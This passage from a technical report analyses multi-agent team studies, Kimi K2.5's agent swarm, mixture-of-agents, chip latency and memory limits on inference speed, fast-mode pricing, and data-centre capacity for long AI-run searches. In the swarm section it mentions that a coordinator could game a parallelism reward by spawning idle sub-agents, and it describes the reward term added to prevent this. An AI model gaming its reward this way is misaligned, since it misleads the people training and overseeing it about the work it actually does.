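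Checking seems to prevent some errors. Agents sometimes fail to use a fact they need even though it came up earlier. The rate of these omissions was 16 to 25% for single agents, 24% for independent teams and 8% for centralised teams, where a coordinator compares the sub-agents' findings. So a coordinator can recover more context than the messages lose, at least on tasks this short. Adding more communication channels, as hybrid teams do, didn't help further. Misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in centralised ones.

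Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams on web research. With models from all three developers, a weak coordinator with strong sub-agents did better than a strong coordinator with weak sub-agents. The differences were only two to five percentage points on 100 tasks, but this thin evidence suggests that good coordination does not make up for weak sub-agents.

### When one agent already does well

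Adding agents helped less on tasks where a single agent already did well. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. In this formula, the benefit of more agents shrinks as the single agent's success rate rises, and disappears at about 45%.

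The rule correctly predicted whether teams would help with software bugs and terminal tasks in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set. It is only a rough boundary, however. Decentralised teams did better than a single agent on office tasks even though the single agent completed 62.9% of them, and centralised teams did much worse on terminal tasks even though a single agent completed only 34.4%.

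Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding, but their statistics for it are weaker than that suggests. The 260 results come from only six task sets, and results from the same set are not independent. When they allowed for this, the term that remained clearly significant was the single agent's success rate on its own, which shows only that teams tend to do well where single agents do. The term for the shrinking benefit had a p-value of 0.105, so chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about one time in ten.

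The full formula explains about 37% of the variation in success rates on results it had not been fitted to, or 41% with another measure of the models' ability. A much simpler formula that uses only ability, tools and number of agents explains 36%, so the measures of coordination add almost nothing to the prediction. One likely reason is that each measure has a single value for each kind of team, which the formula applies to every task regardless of how much the agents communicated. For the earlier version with 180 combinations, Kim and Liu reported 51%.

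The formula is better at ranking the arrangements than at predicting success rates. It picked the best arrangement for 87% of the held-out combinations, compared with 20% for a random choice. These were new combinations on task sets that the formula had already been fitted to, although Kim and Liu describe them as unseen tasks.

The formula was less accurate in a test with three newer models on web research. It predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but it was never the best. The best teams still beat the single agents, by 7% for GPT-5.2, which solved 45% of the tasks alone, and by about 40% for the two Gemini models, which solved 36% and 34% alone. Stronger models can therefore still gain from working in teams when the task is hard enough for them.

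### Kimi's agent swarm

Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to save time by dividing tasks among sub-agents, a system it calls an agent swarm. Only the coordinator learned during this training, while the sub-agents were fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. Training them all together would have made it hard to tell which agent deserved credit, since a right final answer doesn't show that every sub-agent did its part correctly.

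The coordinator at first tended to do all the work itself, even though it could call on sub-agents. The Kimi Team calls this serial collapse. To prevent it, the team used the reward

reward = a · r_parallel + b · r_finish + r_perf,

where r_perf is for the quality of the result, r_parallel for starting sub-agents and r_finish for subtasks that the sub-agents complete. Without r_finish, the coordinator could collect the bonus for parallel work by starting many sub-agents with nothing useful to do. The weights a and b shrank to zero during training, so that in the end only the result counted.

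The team also limited how long a run could take, using a measure called critical steps. A run consists of stages. In each stage t the coordinator takes S_main(t) steps, usually one, and may start a group of sub-agents, of which number i takes S_sub,i(t) steps. The next stage has to wait for the slowest of them, so

critical steps = Σ [S_main(t) + max S_sub,i(t)],

where the sum runs over the stages and the maximum over the sub-agents in each stage.

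Suppose the coordinator takes one step and starts three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, then takes another step and starts three more that need 8, 9 and 10. The run has 81 steps in total but only 1 + 30 + 1 + 10 = 42 critical steps. Dividing the 30-step job into two equal halves would cut this to 27, while dividing the 12-step job would not reduce it at all. The number of critical steps corresponds to the serial depth S of the run. It counts every step as equally long, although a slow website can hold up one sub-agent for much longer than another.

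Moonshot compared the swarm with a single Kimi K2.5 agent on two public tests and one of its own. BrowseComp requires finding facts that are hard to find on the web. WideSearch requires collecting large numbers of facts, and its score combines how many are right with how complete the collection is. Moonshot's own test includes mass downloads, reading more than 100 documents and writing very long texts.

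| Test | Single agent | Single agent that clears its history | Agent swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6% | | 58.3% |

Most of the swarm's 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp comes from avoiding the limit on how much history an agent can take in. The ordinary single agent failed automatically when its history exceeded 256,000 tokens. A single agent that discarded its history whenever it got too long scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the swarm. The swarm avoids the limit by giving each sub-agent its own history and having it pass on only its conclusions.

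On WideSearch, Moonshot also compared how long the swarm and the single agent took to reach the same score. As the target score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time rose from 1.8 to more than 7 times a reference value, while the swarm's rose from 0.6 to 1.6 times that value. The swarm was therefore 3 to 4.5 times as fast, with the largest advantage at the highest target. Kimi's launch announcement gives the same range for the reduction in critical steps, which it says cuts running time by a factor of up to 4.5. It is therefore unclear to what extent Moonshot timed the runs or counted steps.

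Parallel efficiency is the speedup divided by the number of copies. According to the announcement, a swarm can have up to 100 sub-agents, but neither document gives the number used in the timed runs. A speedup of 4.5 is an efficiency of 4.5% if the runs used all 100 sub-agents, or 45% if they used ten. Under Amdahl's law, a speedup of 4.5 with 100 sub-agents would mean that about 21% of the work was serial, so no number of sub-agents could make the search more than about 4.7 times as fast.

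The swarm could have a low efficiency without wasting much computation, because a sub-agent that finishes early stops using tokens and its share of the hardware can serve other users. Working out how much computation the speedup took would require the total tokens used with and without the swarm, which Moonshot doesn't report.

Moonshot, the developer, ran these tests itself, on tasks that favour dividing the work among agents. It designed its in-house test to reward this, and the many facts needed for WideSearch can be looked up separately. A speedup of 4.5 on such tasks is more likely to be near the top of the range of speedups than typical of long searches, where later steps depend on earlier results.

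### Answers that build on one another

Agents can also exchange results without dividing the task. In mixture-of-agents, several copies answer the same question, and each copy in the next layer reads all those answers and writes an improved one. In the last layer, a single model combines the answers into one. With four layers and five copies in each of the first three, this takes 15 answers plus the final one. The copies in a layer can run at the same time, but the layers have to run in order.

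Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, compared this method with voting, debate and repeated revision on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. All the agents were copies of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. The budgets went up to about 20 times the computation for one answer, counting both the arithmetic and the time to read the model's weights from memory. These were the best results for each method:

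| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | | 64.3% |
| Majority vote | 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 copies, 4 layers | 71.4% |

A single agent that repeatedly revised its answer did worse than one that answered once. Voting stopped improving after about ten answers, while mixture-of-agents was still improving at the largest setting tested. Reading other answers therefore seems to provide a benefit that voting does not, even when all the answers come from the same model.

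The advantage is small, however. With 1,000 questions, chance can easily move a score by a point, so debate's lead over voting could be luck. The comparison also uses the best of many settings for debate and mixture-of-agents but only a few for voting, so those two methods had more chances of a lucky high score. The four layers also take about four times as long as a vote, if there is enough hardware to write all the answers in a layer at once. The study's time estimates omit this difference because they measure total computation.

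Adding copies helped more than adding rounds. Debate accuracy improved as agents were added, up to four, while further rounds made no clear difference or lowered it. For mixture-of-agents, the most efficient settings usually had one more copy than the number of layers.

Wunderlich and colleagues also sorted the questions by how often a single answer was right. With 15 to 20 times the computation, average accuracy across all methods rose by 2.2 points from 94.4% on easy questions, by 8.5 points from 53.0% on medium ones, and by 9.0 points from 8.4% on hard ones. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that teams help less when a single agent already does well, but it shows no sudden change at 45%.

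### Changing only the number of agents

Most of these comparisons change both how agents work together and how many there are. But Wu and colleagues varied only the number of agents, from 1 to 32, and kept the instructions, roles and model the same. They used eight tasks, such as building an online shop or a library system. They recorded each team's total tokens and divided that by the number of agents.

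In the experiment, total tokens rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent always used the fewest. Tokens per agent fell at first, reached a minimum at six to eight agents, and then rose. Wu and colleagues call this minimum the optimal team size, which is a strange definition because tokens per agent can fall while the total rises. If one agent needs 100,000 tokens for a task and eight agents together need 400,000, the tokens per agent have halved but the total has quadrupled. The minimum does show where coordination starts to add a lot of overhead, since beyond about eight agents the total grew proportionally faster than the team.

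The measure does not reflect the finished program's quality or how soon it was ready. Wu and colleagues also designed a team with a coordinator and specialised roles, and compared it with existing multi-agent systems. Their team used a similar number of tokens and produced work of competitive quality, but took longer.

Kim and colleagues also varied the team size, again measuring accuracy, with one, three, five, seven and nine agents. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash were most accurate with seven agents and less accurate with nine. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams peaked at a smaller size, and centralised teams gained little beyond five agents.

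From their main experiments, Kim and colleagues derived a formula for the total number of turns that n agents take:

turns = 2.72 · (n + 0.5)^1.724.

The formula gives 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, and the researchers conclude that with more than three or four agents on a fixed budget, each has too little left for its own reasoning. But the formula is based on teams of at most four agents, and teams of the same size took very different numbers of turns. With three agents each, independent teams averaged 11.4 turns and decentralised teams 26.1. The formula therefore mixes the effect of team size with the effect of how the agents communicate, and it is weak evidence about teams of ten, let alone the 10,000 agents used in one recent mathematics run.

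For long searches, the most useful experiment would give teams of different sizes the same research problem, stop them all after the same number of hours, and compare their progress. None of the studies above does this. Moonshot measured the time to reach a given score but let the coordinator choose the number of sub-agents. Mieczkowski and colleagues timed teams of different sizes, but only up to five agents and on programming tasks whose structure they knew beforehand. Economic forecasts therefore use a parallelization exponent for AI researchers that has not been measured directly.

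## Measurements of how fast a single model can run

The speed of one copy is easier to measure than the benefit of running more copies in parallel. Two delays largely determine that speed. For each new token, the chips must read the model's weights (its learned numbers, also called parameters) from memory, and when several chips share a model, they must also exchange results at every layer.

### Reading the weights

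If a chip reads every weight once per token, then

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, can read at most 3.3 terabytes per second from its memory. A model with 70 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so one H100 could generate at most 24 tokens per second, even if the whole model fitted into the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory. With one byte per parameter, the limit is 47 tokens per second.

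For each token, the chip takes 42 milliseconds to read the model's weights from memory and 0.14 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, which is about 140 billion operations. A formula in *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) implies that about 300 copies could share each read before the arithmetic took longer than the reading.

Reading the H100's full memory once takes 24 milliseconds, which allows about 41 tokens per second. Nvidia's newer Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and reads 20 terabytes per second, so it needs about 15 milliseconds. According to *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of personal notes, the time to read a chip's full memory has stayed near 20 milliseconds over many generations of memory. A chip full of weights therefore generates only about 40 to 70 tokens per second for each copy of the model. Going much faster requires spreading the model over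 more chips so that each has less to read.

Extra copies on the same chips add little running time only while they share most of the data the chips read. The copies share the model's weights, but each must reread stored data about its own context for every token it generates. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, Erdil puts this at 36 gigabytes per generated token when the context is 100,000 tokens long. The weights take up about 244 gigabytes, so with seven or more copies, the chips spend more time reading contexts than weights. This matters for long searches because their contexts tend to be long. Some newer designs store much less; DeepSeek-V3, for example, needs about a sixth as much per token of context.

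Copies also share fewer weight reads in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights (the chosen "experts") for each token. Suppose each token uses one expert in 32, chosen at random. A single copy reads 3% of the expert weights per token, while 16 copies generating one token each read about 40% between them, nearly 13 times as much. Once there are a hundred or more copies, the chips already read almost all the experts, so further copies add little to the amount read.

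### Waiting for other chips

Chips share a model by dividing each weight matrix into blocks. Each chip multiplies its block by part of the input, and the chips then exchange and add up their partial results before the next multiplication can start. A typical layer has four such multiplications in a row, so a model with 80 layers needs 320 exchanges per token.

Erdil's simplest model of this gives

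time per token = 2hLr(√N − 1) + M/(NB),

where L is the number of layers, r the exchanges per layer, h the time for a message between neighbouring chips, N the number of chips, M the size of the weights in bytes and B the memory bandwidth of one chip. The square root appears because the chips form a grid and each exchange involves only one row or column. For Llama 3 70B on H100 chips, with h at one microsecond, the formula gives:

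| Chips | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 ms | 0.6 ms | 89 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 64 | 0.7 ms | 4.5 ms | 194 |
| 256 | 0.2 ms | 9.6 ms | 102 |

Going from 8 chips to 26 takes more than three times the hardware and makes the copy 1.5 times as fast. Adding chips beyond 26 makes it slower.

For large models, the shortest possible time in this formula is close to

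3 · (Lrh)^(2/3) · (M/B)^(1/3).

Speed therefore grows with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth makes a copy only 26% faster. Model size affects speed through both M and the number of layers. If the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the parameter count, as it roughly does in one well-known family of models, the exponents add up to 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2, so a model with four times the parameters runs half as fast.

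Both rules fit the available measurements fairly well. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope et al., 2022) reports best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Given the smallest model's time, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Groq's chips had about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, for which the cube-root rule predicts 2.9 times the speed. In 2024 they were two to three times as fast as the fastest service on Nvidia hardware.

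### Why money doesn't buy unlimited speed

*How fast can we perform a forward pass?* (Steinhardt, 2022) gave an earlier estimate of how quickly a model can produce one token. Steinhardt found that doubling the cost per token would quadruple the speed. He explained to a reader that he made the estimate because the speed of research matters if AI systems are doing it.

In his analysis, each chip multiplies an m-by-m block of weights by a batch of b inputs, which takes about 2m²b operations. Halving both m and b cuts the arithmetic per chip to an eighth but the data moved only to a quarter. Moving data then takes most of the time, so the chip finishes in a quarter of the time. Covering the same weights and inputs takes eight times as many chips, each for a quarter of the time, so the cost per token doubles.

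Steinhardt wrote that memory and network delays would eventually end this, but he left them out of the calculation. By his own figures, they matter almost immediately. He expected one multiplication on Nvidia's A100 chips to take four to five microseconds in practice, including about 1.5 microseconds of delay. If the total is 4.5 microseconds, the first doubling of cost would cut the other three to 0.75 but leave the delay unchanged. The multiplication would then take 2.25 microseconds, making it twice as fast instead of four times. Because the delay would remain, no amount of spending could make it more than three times as fast.

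Erdil found that the delay also grows with the number of chips, which is why adding chips eventually slows a model down. His full model has four components, which Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a shorter article on the same work, describes as follows:

- arithmetic time, for the multiplications and additions themselves
- memory time, for moving weights and other data between memory and processor
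- network time, which is the amount of data sent between chips divided by the network's bandwidth
- latency, the fixed delay for starting an operation or an exchange, however little data it involves.

Latency is the main obstacle to fast output. With one common protocol, an exchange among the eight chips of an H100 machine takes 30 microseconds even for a single byte. The fastest protocol still takes about 6.8 microseconds, and starting each multiplication takes about 4 microseconds more. Over the 320 steps of an 80-layer model, these last two delays add up to 3.5 milliseconds, which limits a copy of the model to about 290 tokens per second on any number of H100 chips if each token needs its own pass.

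Erdil then had a program try many combinations of chips and copies, keeping the cheapest one for each speed. At $2 per chip-hour, one of these setups for Llama 3.1 405B uses 8 chips to run 58 copies at 61 tokens per second each, and costs $1.31 per million tokens. The highest possible speed is 122 tokens per second, reached by running a single copy on 48 chips. This doubles the speed but multiplies the price by 167, to about $220 per million tokens at the same rent.

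Few buyers would need the maximum speed, since slightly lower speeds are much cheaper. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Efficient LLM Inference* that slowing Llama 3 70B by 7%, from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second, would let the same system produce nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt by serving many copies at once.

### Ceilings for better hardware

Davies and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, wanted to know how fast models could run on well-designed hardware, including chips that don't exist yet. Their model, LIMINAL, takes the longer of the arithmetic time and the memory time and adds the delays for synchronising chips. It ignores software overhead. In the first version of the study, from July 2025, 128 chips with roughly the memory of Nvidia's Blackwell generation could reach these speeds for one copy:

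| Model | Context of 4,000 tokens | Context of 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2,100 tokens per second | 1,900 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 776 | 743 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 661 | 657 |

LIMINAL's figure for the 405-billion-parameter model is more than six times Erdil's maximum, mostly because LIMINAL assumes shorter communication delays. It allows 1.5 microseconds for each exchange among up to 128 chips, while Erdil's formula, taken from Nvidia's communication software, gives about 22 microseconds for 48 H100 chips. The LIMINAL figures therefore show the speeds that a much better network would allow, which buyers of H100 machines could not have expected.

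Quadrupling the memory bandwidth would roughly triple the maximum speed, to between 1,500 and 2,800 tokens per second with long contexts. Beyond that, synchronisation delays take up a growing share of the time. Davies and colleagues concluded that reaching 10,000 tokens per second would require smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms.

The study also shows how much slower each copy runs when the hardware is shared among many. With short contexts, the 128 chips can run one copy of Llama 3.1 405B at 776 tokens per second or about 12,000 copies at 28 each. With contexts of 128,000 tokens, memory fills up sooner, so the chips can run one copy at 743 tokens per second or about 380 copies at 42 each. Together, the 380 copies produce about 21 times as many tokens per second as the single copy, compared with more than 400 times for short contexts.

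### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding, which sped up single answers in the latency study by Wang and colleagues, lets a large model produce several tokens in one pass. A small model drafts the tokens, and the large model calculates its own probabilities for all of them at once. If the small model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the program keeps the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. For example, if the small model gave a token a 50% chance and the large model gives it 40%, the program keeps it 80% of the time.

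At the first rejection, the program throws away the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token from only those that the large model gives a higher probability than the small one did. With this correction, the text has exactly the same probability distribution as if the large model had written it alone.

If the program keeps each token with probability a, independently, a draft of g tokens yields on average

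(1 − a^g)/(1 − a)

tokens per pass. Suppose a is 80%, a pass through the large model takes 20 milliseconds, and the small model needs 2 per token. A draft of seven tokens yields 3.95 on average in 34 milliseconds, or one every 8.6 milliseconds, which is 2.3 times as fast as the large model alone. Longer drafts don't help, because the program throws most of the extra guesses away. With 20 guesses, the time per token rises to 12.1 milliseconds, and even free guesses could never yield more than five tokens per pass.

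Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70 to 90% for models in the Llama family. At 80%, his model predicts that the method raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second and the price from $6.54 to $7.33 per million tokens. For Llama 3 70B, the speed rises from 69 to 95 tokens per second at about the same price. The fastest commercial service for Llama 3 70B was faster than he predicted for a plain setup, so that provider was probably already using such a method, though it may also have had faster communication software.

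Speculative decoding uses spare parallel capacity to speed up serial generation, as long as a small, fast model can predict a larger model's output. Routine code and standard phrases are easy to predict, but the decisive steps of a hard proof may be much harder. The speedup would then be smaller on the steps where it matters most.

### What companies sell

Several companies now sell faster output from the same model. In the table, prices are for a million output tokens, and only the last speed comes from an outside tester:

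| Service | Model | Speed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fast mode, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5 times standard | $150 (standard: $25) |
| Anthropic's fast mode, later in 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | about 2.5 times standard | $50 |
| OpenAI's Fast mode | GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 2.5 times standard | $60 |
| OpenAI's Ultrafast | GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 14 times standard, or 750 tokens per second | |
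| Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B | 3,431 tokens per second | |

Anthropic's fast mode launched at a list price six times the normal price, as Willison (2026) noted in his blog post *Claude*. A half-price offer reduced this to three times the normal price until 16 February. *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)*, a page from the reseller Vercel, lists the fast version of the later Opus 5 at twice the usual Opus price. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's *Fast mode* listed output prices of $40 for the Opus line and $80 for Fable 5.2, a more expensive model.

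Anthropic says that fast mode runs the same model with the same capabilities at "up to" 2.5 times the output speed. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news item, gives 52.8 tokens per second for Opus 5 at standard speed, so fast mode should reach up to about 130 tokens per second.

These prices don't have to follow costs, since a company can change its profit margin. Running 2.5 times as fast would cost only about 1.6 times as much under Steinhardt's rule. The original premium was far above that, and the later one is close to it.

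OpenAI also guarantees enterprise customers more than 80 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its *Fast mode for API Customers*. The much faster Ultrafast service runs on chips from Cerebras, which makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer and keeps data in memory on the wafer. OpenAI gives Ultrafast's speed as 750 tokens per second, or 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), which gives no price, the service was open only to selected customers in August.

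Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX also keeps the model in memory on the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured its speed by sending 50 requests, one after another, to a private test service, with contexts of 100,000 tokens. The LPX was four times as fast as the next-fastest public service, which reached 870 tokens per second, but part of that lead is due to the test conditions, because the public service was also serving other customers. Nvidia's own demonstration reached 10,996 tokens per second on the same model, which its speaker described as a self-reported figure.

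The measured speed is still far below what memory bandwidth alone would allow. At 40,000 terabytes per second, a full rack of 256 chips could read the model's 31 gigabytes (at one byte per parameter) more than a million times a second. Each token took about 0.29 milliseconds, enough time for about 830 consecutive messages between neighbouring chips at 350 nanoseconds each. This fits Erdil's conclusion that delays between chips limit speed more than bandwidth does, although the long context also takes time to process.

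Each of these chips holds only about 500 megabytes, or 1/576 of a Rubin chip's memory. The 31-billion-parameter model needs about 62 of them to hold its weights, and a large mixture-of-experts model would need more than a thousand, spread over several racks. Nobody has published an independent speed measurement at that size. Nvidia claims that the two kinds of chip working together deliver three to five times the performance of Rubin chips alone on a model with two trillion parameters. Cerebras claims that its new CS4 system doubles the token rate of the previous one.

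### A faster copy or more copies for the same money

If fast mode is 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much per token, a fast copy that writes continuously costs as much per hour as five ordinary copies. At the original price, which was six times the ordinary rate per token, it would have cost as much as 15.

If the search consists of independent guesses, the ordinary copies are the better purchase, because five of them make five times as many attempts per hour as one, while the fast copy makes 2.5 times as many. The fast copy is the better purchase when a single attempt needs a long chain of reasoning to make progress. In Sharma and Chopra's experiment, three successive answers beat a vote among six separate ones, so a copy running three times as fast at twice the price per token would have cost as much as six ordinary copies and done better. In the latency study by Wang and colleagues,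 where answers were longer, votes among ordinary copies eventually overtook the faster copy.

The comparison changes when copies divide one task, because a copy waiting for another writes no tokens and costs nothing. Ordinary copies are cheaper than one fast agent as long as coordination multiplies the number of tokens by less than the premium. Google's centralised teams appear to have used about three times as many tokens as a single agent, so such a team would be cheaper than the fast agent at a premium of six but more expensive at a premium of two.

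By Amdahl's law, if more than 40% of the work is serial, no number of ordinary copies can match a single copy that runs 2.5 times as fast. For a copy that runs 14 times as fast, the threshold is about 7%. A service like Ultrafast could therefore be worth a high price even when most of the work can be split among copies.

Buyers in 2024 seem to have valued speed highly. To match the services on the market, Erdil had to assume that the value of a token rises with about the cube of its speed, so that customers would pay up to eight times as much per token for double the speed. Erdil inferred this from what providers offered, and many of their customers were probably people waiting for a reply.

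For a long search, however, the buyer can also wait. If writing tokens takes all the time, a search that takes an ordinary copy 30 days would take 12 days in fast mode. If half of those 30 days go to running programs or experiments, fast mode shortens the search only to 21 days. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, Anthropic recommends the standard mode for longer autonomous runs and batch work.

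## Calculations of how much computation fixed-speed machines can deliver

The number of tokens that a fleet of copies can write is

total tokens = copies × output speed × time × share of time in use.

Someone who can't buy faster copies can still raise the other three factors. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so 100,000 copies that each write 50 tokens per second without a break produce about 13 trillion tokens. A single chain contains at most about 130 million tokens.

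Kimi K2.5 can take in 256,000 tokens at once, and a copy writing 50 tokens per second would fill that space in 85 minutes. Over 30 days, the longest chain would fill it about 500 times, so its later reasoning can build on most of the earlier reasoning only through notes and summaries.

### Waiting for tools and tests

Agents stop writing whenever they wait for a program to run. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded coding-agent sessions and counts how many agents a machine can serve at once. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* reports a median output of about 150 tokens per turn, and *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* reports a median tool wait of about one second.

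With these median values, a copy running at 50 tokens per second writes for three seconds per turn and waits for one, so it is in use 75% of the time. This lowers the fleet's total to just under 10 trillion tokens and the longest chain to 97 million. A copy 2.5 times as fast would write for 1.2 seconds and still wait for one, so it would complete turns only 1.8 times as fast.

Waits in the benchmark last at most five seconds, but a research problem may need much longer tests. If every turn ended with a ten-minute experiment, each copy would be writing only 0.5% of the time, and 100,000 copies would produce about 65 billion tokens in 30 days. Nearly all the copies would be running an experiment at any moment, so the number of machines for experiments would limit the search more than the number of copies would.

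While a copy waits, the chips can generate text for other copies, but the waiting copy's context must still be stored. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations take up so much of the chips' own memory that operators have to move stored contexts to slower memory or disks.

### How many copies fit on a rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models in detail how Kimi K2.6, an open AI model with a trillion parameters, runs on racks of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. A rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, of which the weights take up 0.5 terabytes. Each copy's context needs about 35 kilobytes per token, or 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens, so the remaining memory could store about 2,900 contexts of that length.

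The rack couldn't serve 2,900 copies at a useful speed, because it has to reread every copy's context for each new token. In theory it can read 576 terabytes per second. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs of the similar Kimi K2.5 and found that real systems reach about 30% of the theoretical speed, with another 5 milliseconds of delay per token. Each of the 2,900 copies would therefore write about 12 tokens per second. At 50 tokens per second each, the rack could serve only about 470 copies, or somewhat more with speculative decoding.

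Arithmetic can set a lower limit, since the chips also have to process the text that each copy reads. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks of GB200 chips and the newer GB300. Epoch AI estimated that all of them together could write between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second, depending on how much input comes with each 1,000 tokens of output. Dividing by the number of racks gives:

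| Input per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second per rack | Racks for 100,000 copies at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 417,000 | 12 |
| 25,000 | 125,000 | 40 |
| 128,000 | 10,400 | 480 |

The figure in the last row is too low for a long search. It assumes that the chips process all 128,000 input tokens again for every 1,000 tokens they write, but an agent that keeps its context in memory only has to process new tokens. The 470 copies in the earlier calculation write about 23,500 tokens per second, more than twice the figure in the last row.

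The benchmark provides a measured figure for agents that do keep their context. Nvidia reports that one GB300 chip can serve 57.5 agents running the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 30 tokens per second or more, with inputs averaging about 27,000 tokens. At that rate, 100,000 agents need about 1,700 chips, or 24 racks. They would need about 71,000 of the older H200 chips, which can serve 1.4 agents each. This gap may be exaggerated, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 setup itself, while Artificial Analysis assembled the H200 setup. The required speed is also slightly uncertain, since Artificial Analysis gives the benchmark's lowest speed level as 20 tokens per second instead of 30.

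### How many copies a data centre can run

Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, is one of the largest data centres. In a September 2026 post quoted in Heffernan's *SpaceX*, Elon Musk wrote that it had 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips. That is about 7,600 racks. At the rates in the table, they could run between 1.6 million and 64 million copies of Kimi K2.6 at 50 tokens per second each. In 30 days, the copies would generate between 200 trillion and 8,000 trillion tokens.

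A single search would get less than this. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic as users of the site, so the capacity is shared. According to Epoch AI, idle time and maintenance mean that AI data centres typically draw only 60 to 80% of their power capacity. A frontier model may also need more computation per token than Kimi K2.6.

Power limits the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the power capacity of Colossus 2's computing equipment at about 946 megawatts, second to Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1,037. About 80% of such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Dividing the 946 megawatts by Musk's chip count gives about 1.7 kilowatts per chip, so the 100,000 agents in Nvidia's measurement would need about 3 megawatts, plus cooling. Nvidia's figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt would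 give about half that, because it counts only the power used by the chips and their memory.

These numbers go out of date quickly. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reports that SpaceXAI expects to have nearly 1.44 million chips across its sites by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. With growth this fast, someone planning a long search may do better to wait for better machines.

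### The longest run worth starting

Suppose someone will buy one machine, run it until a deadline T and never upgrade it. The speed available for the money grows at a rate g, so a machine bought at time t runs at speed H₀e^(gt). The total computation by the deadline is

F = H₀e^(gt) · (T − t).

Buying later gives a faster machine but less time to use it. The derivative of F with respect to t is H₀e^(gt) · [g(T − t) − 1], which is zero when

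T − t = 1/g.

The run that delivers the most computation therefore lasts 1/g. If speed doubles every two years, g is ln 2/2, or 0.35 per year, and this run lasts about 2.9 years. If speed grows 2.5-fold a year, g is 0.92 and the run lasts about 1.1 years.

The exact length of the run matters little. A run half as long as the best one delivers 82% as much computation, and a run twice as long delivers 74%.

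Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out the same trade-off for a fixed amount of work. They were astronomers at the University of Arizona, and the paper is partly a joke about spending the waiting time at the beach, but the mathematics is sound. If a calculation takes N months on today's machines and speed doubles every 18 months, waiting s months means finishing after

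s + N · 2^(−s/18) months.

If computing speed doubles every 18 months, waiting shortens the total time only for calculations that would take more than 18/ln 2, or about 26, months on today's machines. For these, it is best to start once the calculation would take 26 months. A job of 41.2 months should start after a year and would finish about three months sooner than if it had started at once. A ten-year job should start after 40 months and would finish five and a half years from now. *Simulations* (2012), a physics paper that uses the same argument, cautions that the growth in computing power is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. Anyone who had waited for faster machines would then have lost time.

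The length of the best run depends heavily on which growth rate applies. The 2.5-fold figure is the yearly growth Epoch AI found for the leading AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025, but their cost also doubled every year. A buyer with a fixed budget gets only the improvement in computation per dollar, which Epoch AI puts at 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, the best run lasts about 3.3 years.

For one long chain of reasoning, the relevant rate is the growth in the speed of a single copy, which is slower still. Under Erdil's cube-root rule, if memory bandwidth doubled every two years, a copy would get only 12% faster each year, and 1/g would be 8.7 years. Waiting for better hardware therefore helps a serial search much less than one that can use more copies.

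### Adding or changing machines midway

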